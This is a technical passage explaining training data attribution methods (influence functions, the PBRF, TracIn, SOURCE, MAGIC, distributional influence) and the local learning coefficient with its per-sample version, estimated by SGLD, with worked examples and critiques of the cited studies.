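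The Bregman divergence also explains why the Gauss–Newton matrix appears. The divergence has zero slope with respect to the outputs at $w^s$, so the curvature of the network's outputs drops out of the second derivative, leaving exactly $G$. The derivative of the PBRF at $\varepsilon=0$ is therefore $-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(w^s)$, which is the formula used in practice. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore treats damped Gauss–Newton influence as the exact influence for the PBRF rather than an approximation to classical influence. The formula is exact only for the derivative, so using it to predict the effect of a full deletion is still a linear extrapolation.

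### Five parts of the gap

Bae and colleagues then measured how much each departure from cold-start retraining contributes. For each network they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and computed a chain of models that leads from cold-start retraining to the influence estimate. Each link in the chain changes one thing:

- The warm-start gap comes from starting at the trained weights instead of the original ones.
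- The proximity gap comes from adding the damping penalty.
- The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss with the Bregman term.
- The linearization error comes from treating the network's outputs as linear in the weights and the loss as quadratic in the outputs.
- The solver error comes from using LiSSA, the iterative algorithm from the previous section, instead of an exact inverse.

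The size of each part is the average distance between the outputs of neighbouring models on the training data. The scale of the outputs varies between networks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Network and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
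| Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

In the neural networks, nearly all of the discrepancy comes from the three gaps that separate cold-start retraining from the PBRF. The linearization and solver errors, which separate the PBRF from the influence estimate, are usually negligible. The small transformer language model is a partial exception, with a linearization error about a twelfth the size of its warm-start gap. The five numbers in a row sum to an upper bound on the total discrepancy rather than to the total itself, because changes in different directions can cancel.

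The correlations between predicted and measured changes in test loss follow the same pattern. For four convolutional networks on MNIST, the influence estimates had correlations from −0.19 to 0.45 with cold-start retraining, from −0.28 to 0.51 with warm-start retraining, and from 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF. The rank correlations with the PBRF varied more, and the one for LeNet, the smallest network, was only 0.52. The low correlations are imprecise because there were so few deletions, but they are clearly far below the values for the PBRF.

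Bae and colleagues also tested removal more directly. They continued training twice from the same weights, once with the full data and once without the example, and took the difference between the two results. This cancels the effect of longer training, as in the example with the estimate stopped at 3. On four datasets, influence estimates had correlations of 0.52 to 0.92 with this difference, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for ordinary warm-start retraining. So influence functions do partly predict the effect of removing an example from a partly trained network, once the effect of further training is subtracted.

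In a multilayer perceptron trained on MNIST, stronger weight decay reduced every part of the gap, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. More damping made the solver and the linear approximation more accurate but widened the proximity gap. The influence estimates therefore agreed better with the PBRF, but the PBRF was further from retraining. Removing a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearization error and widened the warm-start gap. Wider networks had a smaller linearization error. Depth had no strong effect, although an earlier study had reported one.

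### The response along the training path

The PBRF depends only on the final weights, while other methods follow the example through the training run that produced them. The simplest is TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. As the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains, TracIn follows how the model changes over time with the training set fixed, rather than with an example removed. Its ideal form assumes that training uses one example per step, and credits each example with the fall in the query's loss during the steps that used it. These credits add up exactly to the total fall.

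Real training uses batches, and computing the loss after every step would take too long. In practice, TracIn only has to store checkpoints. It sums the gradient products from the previous section over these checkpoints, multiplying each product by the step size $\eta_t$. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) states that this sum assumes training uses every example once between checkpoints. It also notes the known weakness that outliers with very large gradients get too much influence.

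In the toy model, B's credit for its own loss, summed over all 50 steps, is 0.53, close to the true rise of 0.5 after retraining without B. But an example's credit for reducing the loss can differ from the effect of removing that example. If the training set contains a second copy of B, each copy gets a credit of about 0.28, yet deleting one and retraining has almost no effect, because the other still brings $w_2$ to 0.995.

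Unrolled differentiation does estimate the effect of a change in the data. It treats the final weights as a function of the weight $1+\varepsilon$ on example $i$ and differentiates through every step. Let $r_t$ be the derivative of the weights after step $t$ with respect to $\varepsilon$, with $r_0=0$. For plain stochastic gradient descent with batches of $m$ examples,

$$r_{t+1} = (I-\eta_tH_t)\,r_t-\frac{\eta_t}{m}\,\delta_t\,\nabla\ell_i(w_t),$$

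where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the average loss on the batch, and $\delta_t$ is 1 if the batch contains the example and 0 otherwise. Each use of the example adds a push to the weights. Every later step then shrinks the accumulated push along curved directions and leaves it alone along flat ones. The calculation needs no convergence and no inverse. Run forwards, however, it requires a vector as long as the network's weights for each training example under study.

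SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, derived from this recursion, replaces the individual steps with a few segments. Wang and colleagues describe its main assumption: within a segment, the curvature and the gradients are stationary and independent of each other. The sum over the steps then has a closed form. Take a direction in which the average loss has curvature $h$, and let $g$ be the component of the example's average gradient along it. A segment of $K$ steps with step size $\eta$ multiplies the response from earlier segments by $(1-\eta h)^K$ and adds

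$$-\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^K}{h}\cdot\frac{g}{n}.$$

For 100 steps with step size 0.1, the first fraction is 1 at a curvature of 1, the same as the ordinary inverse. At a curvature of 0.001, the inverse is 1,000 but the fraction is only about 10, because 100 steps are too few to move the weights far in such a shallow direction. The limited length of training thus has the same effect as damping in the classical formula.

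SOURCE requires storing a few checkpoints and a curvature estimate for each segment, but not the weights at every step. Each segment's contribution is computed separately, which shows whether an example mattered early or late in training. The formula can also account for the optimiser and for changes in the step size. The stationarity assumption is probably least accurate at the beginning of training, when gradients and curvature change fastest.

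MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, computes the derivative without averaging over segments. It needs a fixed set of starting weights and a fixed batch order, because otherwise the trained model isn't a function of the data at all. After the run, one computes the gradient $s_T=\nabla\phi(w_T)$ at the final weights $w_T$ and works backwards through training. For plain gradient descent, the backward step is

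$$s_t = (I-\eta_tH_t)\,s_{t+1},$$

and at each step every example in the batch has $-\tfrac{\eta_t}{m}\nabla\ell_i(w_t)^\top s_{t+1}$ added to its score. When the calculation reaches the first step, the scores are the derivatives of $\phi$ with respect to the weights of all the training examples. Optimisers with momentum or other internal state need extra terms, because a change in the data also changes that state.

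The backward pass needs the network's weights at every step, in reverse order, and storing all of them would take far too much space, so MAGIC uses an algorithm called REPLAY. According to *GUILD* (2026), a paper on collecting data for imitation learning, REPLAY saves only some checkpoints and reconstructs each intermediate model by rerunning the updates from the nearest earlier checkpoint. In a run of 10,000 steps, for example, saving every hundredth weight vector means storing 100 vectors and rerunning at most 99 steps to reach any model.

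The predicted effect of removing a group of examples is the negative sum of their scores. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that one backward pass therefore yields predictions for every subset of the training data. But each new query needs its own pass through all of training, so MAGIC suits a few important queries better than thousands of minor ones. Ilyas and Engstrom describe MAGIC's predictions as near-exact by the standard metrics.

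Even an exact derivative does not reliably predict the effect of deleting an example entirely. In the toy model, the exact derivative predicts that deleting B will raise B's loss by about 0.00015, but retraining without B raises it by 0.5. With B at 90% of its weight, training would still bring $w_2$ to 0.991, so small changes in that weight have almost no effect on the final model. Deleting B has a large effect because no other example in the dataset trains $w_2$. This is an extreme case, and in a large dataset other examples usually supply most of the same information.

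### The distribution over random seeds

MAGIC fixes the random seed to get a definite target. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) lets the seed vary and takes the resulting distribution of trained networks as the target. Each network gives a value of $\phi$, so $\phi$ also has a distribution, with $P$ for runs on the full data and $P_{-i}$ for runs without example $i$. The distributional influence of example $i$ is a measure of the difference between $P$ and $P_{-i}$.

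The measure can be the difference in means, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that the values of one distribution must move to match the other. Suppose every run assigns a probability of 0.5 to some label when an example is in the data, but half the runs assign 0.1 and half assign 0.9 when it is removed. Removing the example leaves the mean unchanged, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.4. One can estimate these quantities without retraining on the reduced data by training several models on the full data, shifting each by its predicted response to the deletion, and comparing the shifted models with the originals.

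On a one-dimensional regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing the point with the largest Wasserstein distance shifted the mean prediction only modestly but made the retrained models far less certain. Removing a different point changed the mean most. They also removed a random tenth of the data 20 times from each of two datasets and ranked the removals by their effect. The top tenth by mean effect and the top tenth by change in variance overlapped by 8% on Concrete, a small dataset for predicting the strength of concrete, and by 11% on MNIST. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10%. Some of the disagreement may come from error in the variance estimates, which used 50 runs per subset. The rankings by mean effect and Wasserstein distance overlapped much more, by 47% on Concrete and 54% on MNIST.

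Their experiment on single deletions offers another explanation for the poor correlations with retraining. They trained a small network on the Concrete dataset, used unrolled differentiation to predict its output on a fixed query after each deletion, and then retrained without each example from independent seeds. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero across individual runs, but approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of seeds. Deleting one example had a predictable effect, but it was tiny compared with the variation between runs.

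The distributional view also leads to a derivation of influence functions that doesn't need a convex loss or a unique minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, if training goes on for long enough, the response from unrolled differentiation approaches the classical formula. The theorem has six conditions:

- The Hessian of the total loss and the gradient of the example's loss are bounded and Lipschitz continuous, which means that they don't change abruptly.
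- The step sizes have an infinite sum, but their squares have a finite one.
- The weights and the response stay bounded throughout training.
- At every local minimum, the example's gradient has no component along the flat directions.
- The non-zero curvatures at the minima all exceed some positive number.
- Gradient descent with infinitely small steps, started near the minima, converges to them uniformly and fast enough for its distance from the end point, added up over time, to be finite.

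Then, on every run whose weights approach local minima instead of saddle points, the pair of weights and response approaches, with probability one, the set of pairs

$$\big(w^*,\;-H^{+}\nabla\ell_i(w^*)+v\big),\qquad Hv=0.$$

The pseudoinverse $H^+$ inverts the non-zero curvatures and sets the flat directions to zero. Influence functions omit the vector $v$, the leftover component along the flat directions, which depends on the path training took and may never converge.

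Several of these conditions are strong. Step sizes proportional to $1/t$ satisfy the second one, but a constant step size does not, and real runs stop after finitely many steps. The lower bound on the curvatures excludes some singular models. For the loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ from the first section, every point $(0,b)$ is a minimum, and the curvature across the valley floor there is $2b^4$, which approaches zero as $b$ shrinks. The theorem therefore covers networks with flat valley floors only if the nonzero curvatures across the floor don't get arbitrarily close to zero.

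In a test on the Concrete dataset, the predictions of unrolled differentiation and influence functions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training, and they agreed more closely when the step size was smaller. Leaving out $v$ changed the predictions little because the gradient of the network's output had only a tiny component along the flat directions.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove a theorem about models drawn from a distribution proportional to $e^{-\beta L(w)}$, as in the local posterior but without a prior that keeps the weights near one solution. The theorem concerns turning samples for the full data into samples for slightly reweighted data by giving each weight vector a small shift. As $\beta$ grows, the shift given by influence functions is the best possible one to leading order, provided that, among other conditions, the example's loss is the same at every global minimum.

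The two theorems concern small changes at the end of long training. The experiments suggest that influence functions capture some distributional effects better than others. On MNIST, removing the examples that influence functions identified and retraining did reduce the variance between runs. But when Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested how well each method ranked random subsets by their effect on this variance, every method except unrolled differentiation did poorly.

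### Whether the proximal objective answers the question

People who ask what removing an example would do usually mean retraining without it. The PBRF keeps the network's outputs and weights near their trained values, so it can't represent a run in which the network would have learned something different. Suppose an early batch pushes a network towards one of two solutions to a task, and the rest of the data reinforces that solution. By the end of training, the network fits the examples in that batch easily and their gradients are close to zero. The PBRF assigns them almost no influence, even if training without them would have led to the other solution. B is a small-scale example of the same kind.

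The methods that follow the training path avoid only part of this problem. SOURCE can show that an example had a large effect early on, and researchers can also measure influence at successive checkpoints. But the theorem about long training implies that, away from the flat directions, later steps gradually erase the early contribution from the derivative. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) found a related limit in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*. They examined five questionable assumptions behind influence functions and concluded that most have workable remedies. The exception was the assumption that the weights with and without the change in the data stay close together. These weights drift apart as training goes on, so influence loses predictive power even if the training contains no randomness. The paper illustrated this with BERT, a language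 model, and with ResNet image networks.

One argument for the PBRF is that many uses of influence functions don't involve retraining. *if influence functions are not approximating leave one out*, a LessWrong post that draws partly on the views of Roger Grosse, considers what else the scores could be for, given that they match the effect of removal poorly. One possibility is that they describe the finished model, by estimating how its other behaviour would change if it had to do worse on one training example while staying as close as possible to its present outputs. This may be the more useful quantity for a large language model, since researchers are studying the existing model and won't train it again.

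Some evidence suggests that the scores are useful in this role. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of a set of MNIST images and ranked all the images by self-influence. When they computed self-influence from the PBRF, the top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the relabeled images. Influence function estimates were similarly effective. Their only baseline was checking images at random, which is easy to beat. Schioppa and colleagues corrected wrong predictions in both language and image tasks by fine-tuning the model for a few steps on influential examples. This makes only a small change to the trained weights, which is the case where the approximation should work.

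The defence doesn't show that the PBRF predicts the effect of retraining. The low correlations that Bae and colleagues measured may partly reflect noise between runs, as the Concrete experiment suggests. But that experiment used a small regression network and unrolled differentiation, so it doesn't establish that damped influence functions for a ResNet or a language model would also agree with retraining after averaging over seeds. A developer can reasonably rely on a PBRF-based score to correct an existing classifier with a few more training steps, but using the score to decide whether to drop a data source from the next training run relies on a hypothesis until someone has tested it by retraining.

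## The local learning coefficient and its per-example version

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how precisely the trained weights $w^*$ must be set to keep the average loss low. Let $V(\tau)$ be the volume of weight vectors in a small ball around $w^*$ whose average loss exceeds the loss at $w^*$ by less than a tolerance $\tau$. The LLC measures how fast $V(\tau)$ shrinks as $\tau$ shrinks. The per-sample LLC (pLLC) divides an estimate of the LLC among the examples.

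### Volume scaling

Suppose a model has one weight and its average loss is $w^2$. The loss is within the tolerance $\tau$ when $|w|<\sqrt{\tau}$, an interval of width $2\tau^{1/2}$. If the loss is $w^4$ instead, the width is $2\tau^{1/4}$. The exponents $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac14$ are the LLCs of the two minima. Making the tolerance 16 times smaller divides the first interval's width by 4 but the second's by only 2. Each time the tolerance is halved, specifying the weight takes another half a bit for the first loss and another quarter of a bit for the second.

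In a regular model with $d$ parameters, the loss is quadratic in every direction, so the volume is proportional to $\tau^{d/2}$ and the LLC is $d/2$. For the valley from the first section, with curvatures 100 and 1, the low-loss region is an ellipse of area $0.63\,\tau$, and the LLC is 1. Quadrupling the steep curvature would halve the area at every tolerance but leave the exponent unchanged.

Singular models can have a smaller LLC. The two-weight network with loss $(uv-1)^2$ has a flat valley floor along the curve $uv=1$. As $\tau$ shrinks, the low-loss band gets narrower in proportion to $\tau^{1/2}$ but no shorter, so its LLC is $\tfrac12$ rather than 1. For the loss $w_1^2w_2^4$, Lau and colleagues give an LLC of $\tfrac14$. Following Watanabe, they state the general law as

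$$V(\tau) \approx c\,\tau^{\lambda(w^*)}\,(-\log\tau)^{m-1} \quad\text{as } \tau\to 0,$$

where $\lambda(w^*)$ is the LLC, which is always a rational number, and the multiplicity $m$ is a positive integer. The symbol $\lambda$ is standard here and has nothing to do with the damping $\lambda$ of the earlier sections. Watanabe's original coefficient describes the best minima in the whole parameter space. The local version is more practical because, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out, one rarely has access to a global minimum.

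The logarithm matters when $m$ is larger than 1. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses the loss $u^2v^2$, which has $m=2$ and an LLC of $\tfrac12$, as a test case. The volume within the square where both weights lie between $-1$ and 1 gives an apparent exponent of 0.35 at a tolerance of 0.01 and only 0.44 at a tolerance of one in a million. A correct method applied at a finite tolerance can therefore give too low a value.

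The LLC is invariant under smooth, invertible changes of coordinates. Such a change multiplies volumes near $w^*$ by a factor between two positive constants, which affects $c$ but not the exponent. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it therefore leaves the LLC unchanged, although it changes the curvature of the loss.

The LLC measures how precisely a particular model must specify a function, so a complex function can have a low LLC. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single weight $w$ that computes $w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is the identity and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The LLC is $\tfrac12$ at $w=1$, where the model computes the identity, but only $\tfrac1{16}$ at $w=0$, where it computes the lookup table, because $w^8$ barely changes near zero. Whether the LLC also tracks some more general simplicity in neural networks is an open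 question.

### The local posterior and the estimator

Nobody can measure a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC from the average loss over the local posterior,

$$p(w)\propto \exp\left(-\beta L(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right).$$

Here $L$ is the total training loss, the inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly it favours weights close to $w^*$.

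To see why this works, leave out the $\gamma$ term and suppose the volume is exactly proportional to $\tau^\lambda$, where $\tau$ is now the excess of the total loss. The amount of weight space at an excess close to $\tau$ is then proportional to $\tau^{\lambda-1}$, and the posterior multiplies it by $e^{-\beta\tau}$. The result is a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/\beta$. Multiplying the average excess by $\beta$ recovers the exponent, which gives the estimator

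$$\hat\lambda=\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L(w)]-L(w^*)\right).$$

For the loss $aw^2$, the posterior is a normal distribution with variance $1/(2a\beta)$ and the average loss is $1/(2\beta)$, so the estimate is $\tfrac12$ regardless of $a$. For the loss $w^4$, the estimate is $\tfrac14$.

The variance of the same gamma distribution is $\lambda/\beta^2$, so one can also estimate the LLC from the variance of the losses, without knowing the loss at the minimum. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* tests a variance-based estimator when an unknown constant is added to the loss. Noise in the measured losses adds to their variance, so the estimator needs to correct for it.

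If the loss follows an exact power law, any $\beta$ gives the same estimate, but real loss landscapes look different at different scales. For example, the loss $w^4+0.0001w^2$ has an LLC of $\tfrac12$ because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero, where the loss is below about $10^{-8}$. Samples with much higher losses reflect the quartic term and give an estimate near $\tfrac14$. A higher $\beta$ keeps the samples closer to the minimum, so the estimate reflects finer structure. If $\beta$ is too low, the samples may leave the valley.

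Lau and colleagues set $\beta=1/\log n$, which is about $1/11$ for the 60,000 training images of MNIST. This choice follows from Watanabe's result about the free energy, the negative logarithm of the total posterior mass of a region. For a neighbourhood of $w^*$, the free energy grows with the dataset size $n$ as $L(w^*)+\lambda\log n$, and the average loss at this $\beta$ has the same leading terms. The theory concerns a ball around $w^*$, while the practical method uses the soft $\gamma$ penalty. Lau and colleagues conjecture that both give the same coefficient under suitable conditions on $\gamma$, but have not proved it.

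The effect of $\gamma$ is easy to calculate for a quadratic loss. A direction with curvature $h$ contributes

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\beta h}{\beta h+\gamma}$$

to the estimate. This is close to $\tfrac12$ for a steep direction and close to zero for a flat one. In the valley with curvatures 100 and 1 and with $\beta=1$, the estimate is about 0.75 for $\gamma=1$ and about 0.25 for $\gamma=100$, although the LLC is 1. A large $\gamma$ makes the estimate depend more on the penalty than on the loss. A small one may let the samples drift far along nearly flat directions, sometimes into regions with lower loss than $w^*$.

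### Sampling with SGLD

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws approximate samples from the local posterior. It starts at $w^*$ and repeats the update

$$\Delta w=-\frac{\eta}{2}\left[\frac{\beta n}{m}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla\ell_i(w)+\gamma\,(w-w^*)\right]+\xi,\qquad \xi\sim N(0,\eta I),$$

where $B$ is a random batch of $m$ examples and $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient term pulls the weights towards lower loss, the $\gamma$ term pulls them back towards $w^*$, and the random noise $\xi$ pushes them around. The estimate of the LLC uses the average loss along this path in place of the expectation. Each step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training.

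Lau and colleagues found the step size to be the most important setting. If it is too small, the weights have not spread out by the end of the run, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the weights overshoot. Along a direction where $\beta h+\gamma=a$, the update inflates the variance by a factor of $1/(1-\eta a/4)$, even without batch noise. The variance is a third too large when $\eta a=1$, and the run diverges as $\eta a$ approaches 4. As with the iterative solvers for influence functions, the steepest direction limits the step size, while the shallow directions need many steps.

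Lau and colleagues detect numerical errors by calculating the probability that a more exact sampler would accept each step. They recommend an average between 0.9 and 0.95, since a low value indicates large errors. They also recommend a $\gamma$ between 1 and 10, and discarding all samples from before the loss levels off. In their experiments they kept only the last 10% of each run. If the loss is still rising, the estimate can be much too low. Even with these precautions, the estimate can be negative, either because $w^*$ was not a minimum or because the path reached a region of lower loss.

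### How accurate the estimates are

The main test uses deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear units. Their loss landscapes are singular, yet a theorem from 2024 gives their learning coefficients exactly. Lau and colleagues generated about 550 random networks of this kind with up to roughly 100 million parameters, and their estimates followed the theoretical values closely. The largest networks needed a step size 25 times smaller than the smallest networks did, and five times as many steps. The theorem gives the lowest LLC among the global minima, though, while the experiment measured the LLC at a randomly chosen one. *From Global to Local* (2025) later used deep linear networks to compare samplers, and found that versions of SGLD that adapt the step size to each weight were more accurate.

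Nobody knows the true LLC of an ordinary deep network. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image network, on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the LLC estimate and raised test accuracy, even though most runs ended with a training loss near zero. A measure of complexity should behave this way, but the result only supports comparisons between similar networks. They also removed the occasional negative or divergent estimates by hand.

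*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extended the method to the Pythia language models, the largest of which has 6.9 billion parameters. One estimate for that model took about 3.5 hours on a single high-end GPU. The step size fell from $10^{-3}$ for the smallest model to $3\times10^{-6}$ for the largest. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that SGLD is not guaranteed to converge here, and that calibrating it can take a lot of computation when there is no known value to compare with. The exact algorithm in that paper covers polynomials in two variables.

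### The data-refined LLC

The LLC depends on the data as well as the weights, because the data determine which changes to the weights raise the loss. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses this to measure how complex a network is with respect to a chosen kind of data. Its data-refined LLC uses the chosen distribution instead of the training distribution for both the sampling and the average loss. The paper also restricts the sampling to one component of the network at a time, with all other weights fixed.

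They applied both refinements to a small transformer with two layers of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Two of its heads continue repeated patterns, so that after a sequence such as "A B … A" they predict "B". At the end of training, these two heads had nearly identical values on general text, but one had a much higher value than the other on computer code, where such patterns are common. The measure had correctly predicted a difference in function: when they disabled each head in turn, the predictions that worsened most without the higher-valued head involved more punctuation and special characters. But Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trust only the order of their estimates, not the values, because they had no true LLC to compare with and often measured weights that were probably not at a minimum of the loss.

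Computing the LLC on a single example would not give a useful per-example measure. Suppose a network with one output fits an example exactly under squared error. If the output has a nonzero gradient with respect to the weights, the loss on that example is quadratic in one direction and flat in all the others, so the LLC is $\tfrac12$ whether the example is labelled correctly or not. The sampler could also move to weights that perform badly on all other examples.

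### The per-sample LLC

The pLLC avoids this by sampling from the posterior for the whole training set and recording each example's loss along the way. Since the total loss is a sum over examples, so is the estimate of the LLC:

$$\hat\lambda_i=\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_i(w)]-\ell_i(w^*)\right),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^n\hat\lambda_i=\hat\lambda.$$

In this convention, the examples' shares sum to the LLC. The other convention multiplies each share by $n$, so the values average to the LLC. *Interpreting Complexity* writes the LLC as a sum over inputs, but its formula for a single input includes the factor $n$ and omits $\beta$. Taken literally, the formula gives values that average to $\log n$ times the LLC. These differences in scaling don't change the ranking of examples within a run, but they matter when comparing values from datasets of different sizes. One can also record the loss on an image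 from outside the training set, but its value is then not part of the sum.

The pLLC can be computed by hand when a model fits a single number $w$ to the points 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. With the loss $\tfrac12(w-y)^2$ for each point, the minimum is at 4 and the total curvature is 5, so with $\gamma=0$ the posterior has variance $1/(5\beta)$. Moving $w$ slightly up from 4 lowers the loss on the point 10, and moving it down by the same amount raises it. These changes cancel on average except for the contribution from the curvature, which is the same for every point. Each point therefore has a pLLC of 0.1, and the five values sum to the LLC of $\tfrac12$. The outlier at 10 has the same pLLC as the point at 3, although its loss is much higher.

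A single pLLC can be negative even with perfect sampling, because $w^*$ minimises the total loss and not the loss of each example. Suppose a model outputs $w^2$, and three examples have the label $-1$ while a fourth has the label 1. Under squared error the best weight is 0. Any small change to this weight brings the output closer to 1 and lowers the loss on the fourth example, so that example's pLLC is negative as long as the samples stay near zero. The model has failed to learn the fourth example's odd label, which shows that a high pLLC can be a sign of a wrong label only once the network has fitted that label.

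### Wrong labels and ordinary digits

The inverse temperature explains why a wrong label that the network has learned should have a high pLLC. Suppose a change in the weights makes the network forget one image's wrong label, raising that image's loss by 5 and leaving all other losses unchanged. With $\beta=1/11$, the posterior density falls only to 63% of its value, so the sampler can easily reach such weights. Losing a feature that the network needs for a thousand images would raise the total loss by 5,000 and reduce the density by a factor of about $e^{455}$, so the sampler is far less likely to reach weights that lack a mechanism many examples share.

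*Interpreting Complexity* illustrates how fragile an exception can be with a small network of two ReLU units meant to respond only to inputs near a point $p$. Two such units actually produce a step, because the output stays high to the right of $p$, but a third unit can bring it back to zero. If the response then covers inputs within 0.01 of $p$, shifting the three thresholds together by 0.01 removes the response at $p$ while affecting almost no other input. At the fitted weights, the loss on $p$ and its gradient are both zero, so a score based only on the gradient's size would not detect the exception.

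The post's main experiment, described in the first section, used 10% wrong labels and a classifier with 256 hidden units. The mislabelled and correctly labelled images started with similarly low losses, but after a couple of SGLD steps the mislabelled images had higher losses. A linear regression on each image's sequence of losses then identified the mislabelled images with an accuracy above 0.95, and 96% of the images it flagged were mislabelled. If 10% of the evaluated images had wrong labels, calling every image correct would score 0.90, so the accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The post does not report what share of the wrong labels the regression found. In a similar test, Adam and colleagues used the variance of each image's loss instead of its mean, and separated mislabelled from normal images with a ROC score of 95.8, where 100 is perfect. Adam also wrote the post, so this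 is not independent confirmation.

MNIST without added errors has no ground truth for which images are complex, so one can only judge the ranking by eye. The pLLC did not correlate with the initial loss, so it is probably not just the loss in another form. It could still reflect another simple property, such as the size of the gradient or how close an image is to the boundary between two classes, because the post did not compare rankings by the pLLC with rankings by these measures. The calculation is fast, taking about 30 seconds on a laptop to record 1,000 steps for 3,000 images.

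### Loss traces

The pLLC reduces a sampling run to one number per example. *Interpreting Complexity* also keeps each example's loss at every step. The loss trace of example $i$ is the list of changes $\ell_i(w_t)-\ell_i(w^*)$, where $w_t$ is the weight vector after step $t$. If two examples rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together as the sampler disturbs that mechanism. The post groups the traces with t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a map.

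On this map, mislabelled training images formed a cluster apart from correctly labelled test images. The post interprets the cluster as a shared "fingerprint" of memorization. However, the two groups also differed in whether the network had trained on them. Within the clusters, similar-looking images were neighbours, and the 1s were arranged by slant.

Images also clustered by label, most tightly before any training, when the network could not have learned anything about them. The author attributes this to the noise in SGLD, which raises some of the network's outputs at random and so changes the loss on all images with the same label at once. The author is therefore suspicious of the label clusters, but regards the separate cluster of mislabelled images, which appeared only during training, as real evidence about the network.

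A commenter objected to treating the trace as a vector, arguing that once the sampler has converged, its steps are random draws from the same distribution, so their order carries no information. Before that, the trace mixes the approach to the distribution with the sampling from it. In a reply that the author endorsed, another commenter agreed that the order carries no information but pointed out that the method compares different examples at the same weights. The product of two traces, averaged over the steps, estimates how strongly the two losses move together over the posterior. One can therefore compare traces only within a single run, which the author planned to add to the post.

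The reply leaves one problem unsolved. These products include each loss's average rise as well as its fluctuations, so two examples whose losses both rise a lot will have similar traces even if their fluctuations are unrelated. If each average rise is twice the typical fluctuation, the similarity after scaling both traces to length one is 0.8, where 1 means identical. The mislabelled images may therefore cluster only because their losses all rise steadily, rather than because the network memorizes them in a similar way. The loss kernel avoids this problem by using covariances, which subtract the averages first.

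### Modular arithmetic and temperature

For a task with more internal structure, *Interpreting Complexity* trained a two-layer transformer to add modulo 10 and multiply modulo 29. Modular arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division, so $6\times 5$ modulo 29 is 1. There are 100 possible additions and 841 possible multiplications, so the paper duplicated the additions in the sampling data to make both tasks count equally. It also wrote both kinds of problem with the same number and types of symbols.

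The traces clustered by task, and within each task by answer. Multiplications by zero formed separate clusters, while multiplications of two single-digit numbers with small answers were mixed in with the additions. The average pLLC was lowest for multiplying by zero, followed by adding zero and adding one. It was by far the highest for multiplications with two-digit numbers. This order is plausible, since a model can answer any multiplication by zero from the zero alone.

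Multiplications with answers below 10 had a much lower pLLC than the rest, and the post suggests that they share a mechanism with addition. A simpler explanation is answer frequency. Every addition has an answer between 0 and 9, so after the duplication each answer from 1 to 9 was four times as common in the data as any answer from 10 to 28. The posterior would then constrain the weights that produce these answers more tightly, whether or not the two tasks share any other mechanism. Giving the problems the same format removes differences between the inputs, but it doesn't make the answers equally common.

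The results changed with the temperature, which is the inverse of $\beta$. A table of the pLLC for all multiplications showed spirals of simple problems that share an answer at the lowest of three temperatures, but no strong pattern at the highest. The author proposes that temperature works like a microscope's magnification. Each temperature would disturb only mechanisms below a certain efficiency, meaning how much the total loss depends on them, and so reveal structure at a different scale.

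The calculation with one exception and a thousand images supports the basic idea, but the post is inconsistent about the effect of temperature. It first describes high temperature, correctly, as letting the sampler roam more widely. Later it describes high temperature as restricting the sampler to the least efficient mechanisms, which would require a low temperature. It also describes the clusters inconsistently, with the additions forming a single blob at high temperature in one passage, and forming distinct clusters while the multiplications are the blob in another.

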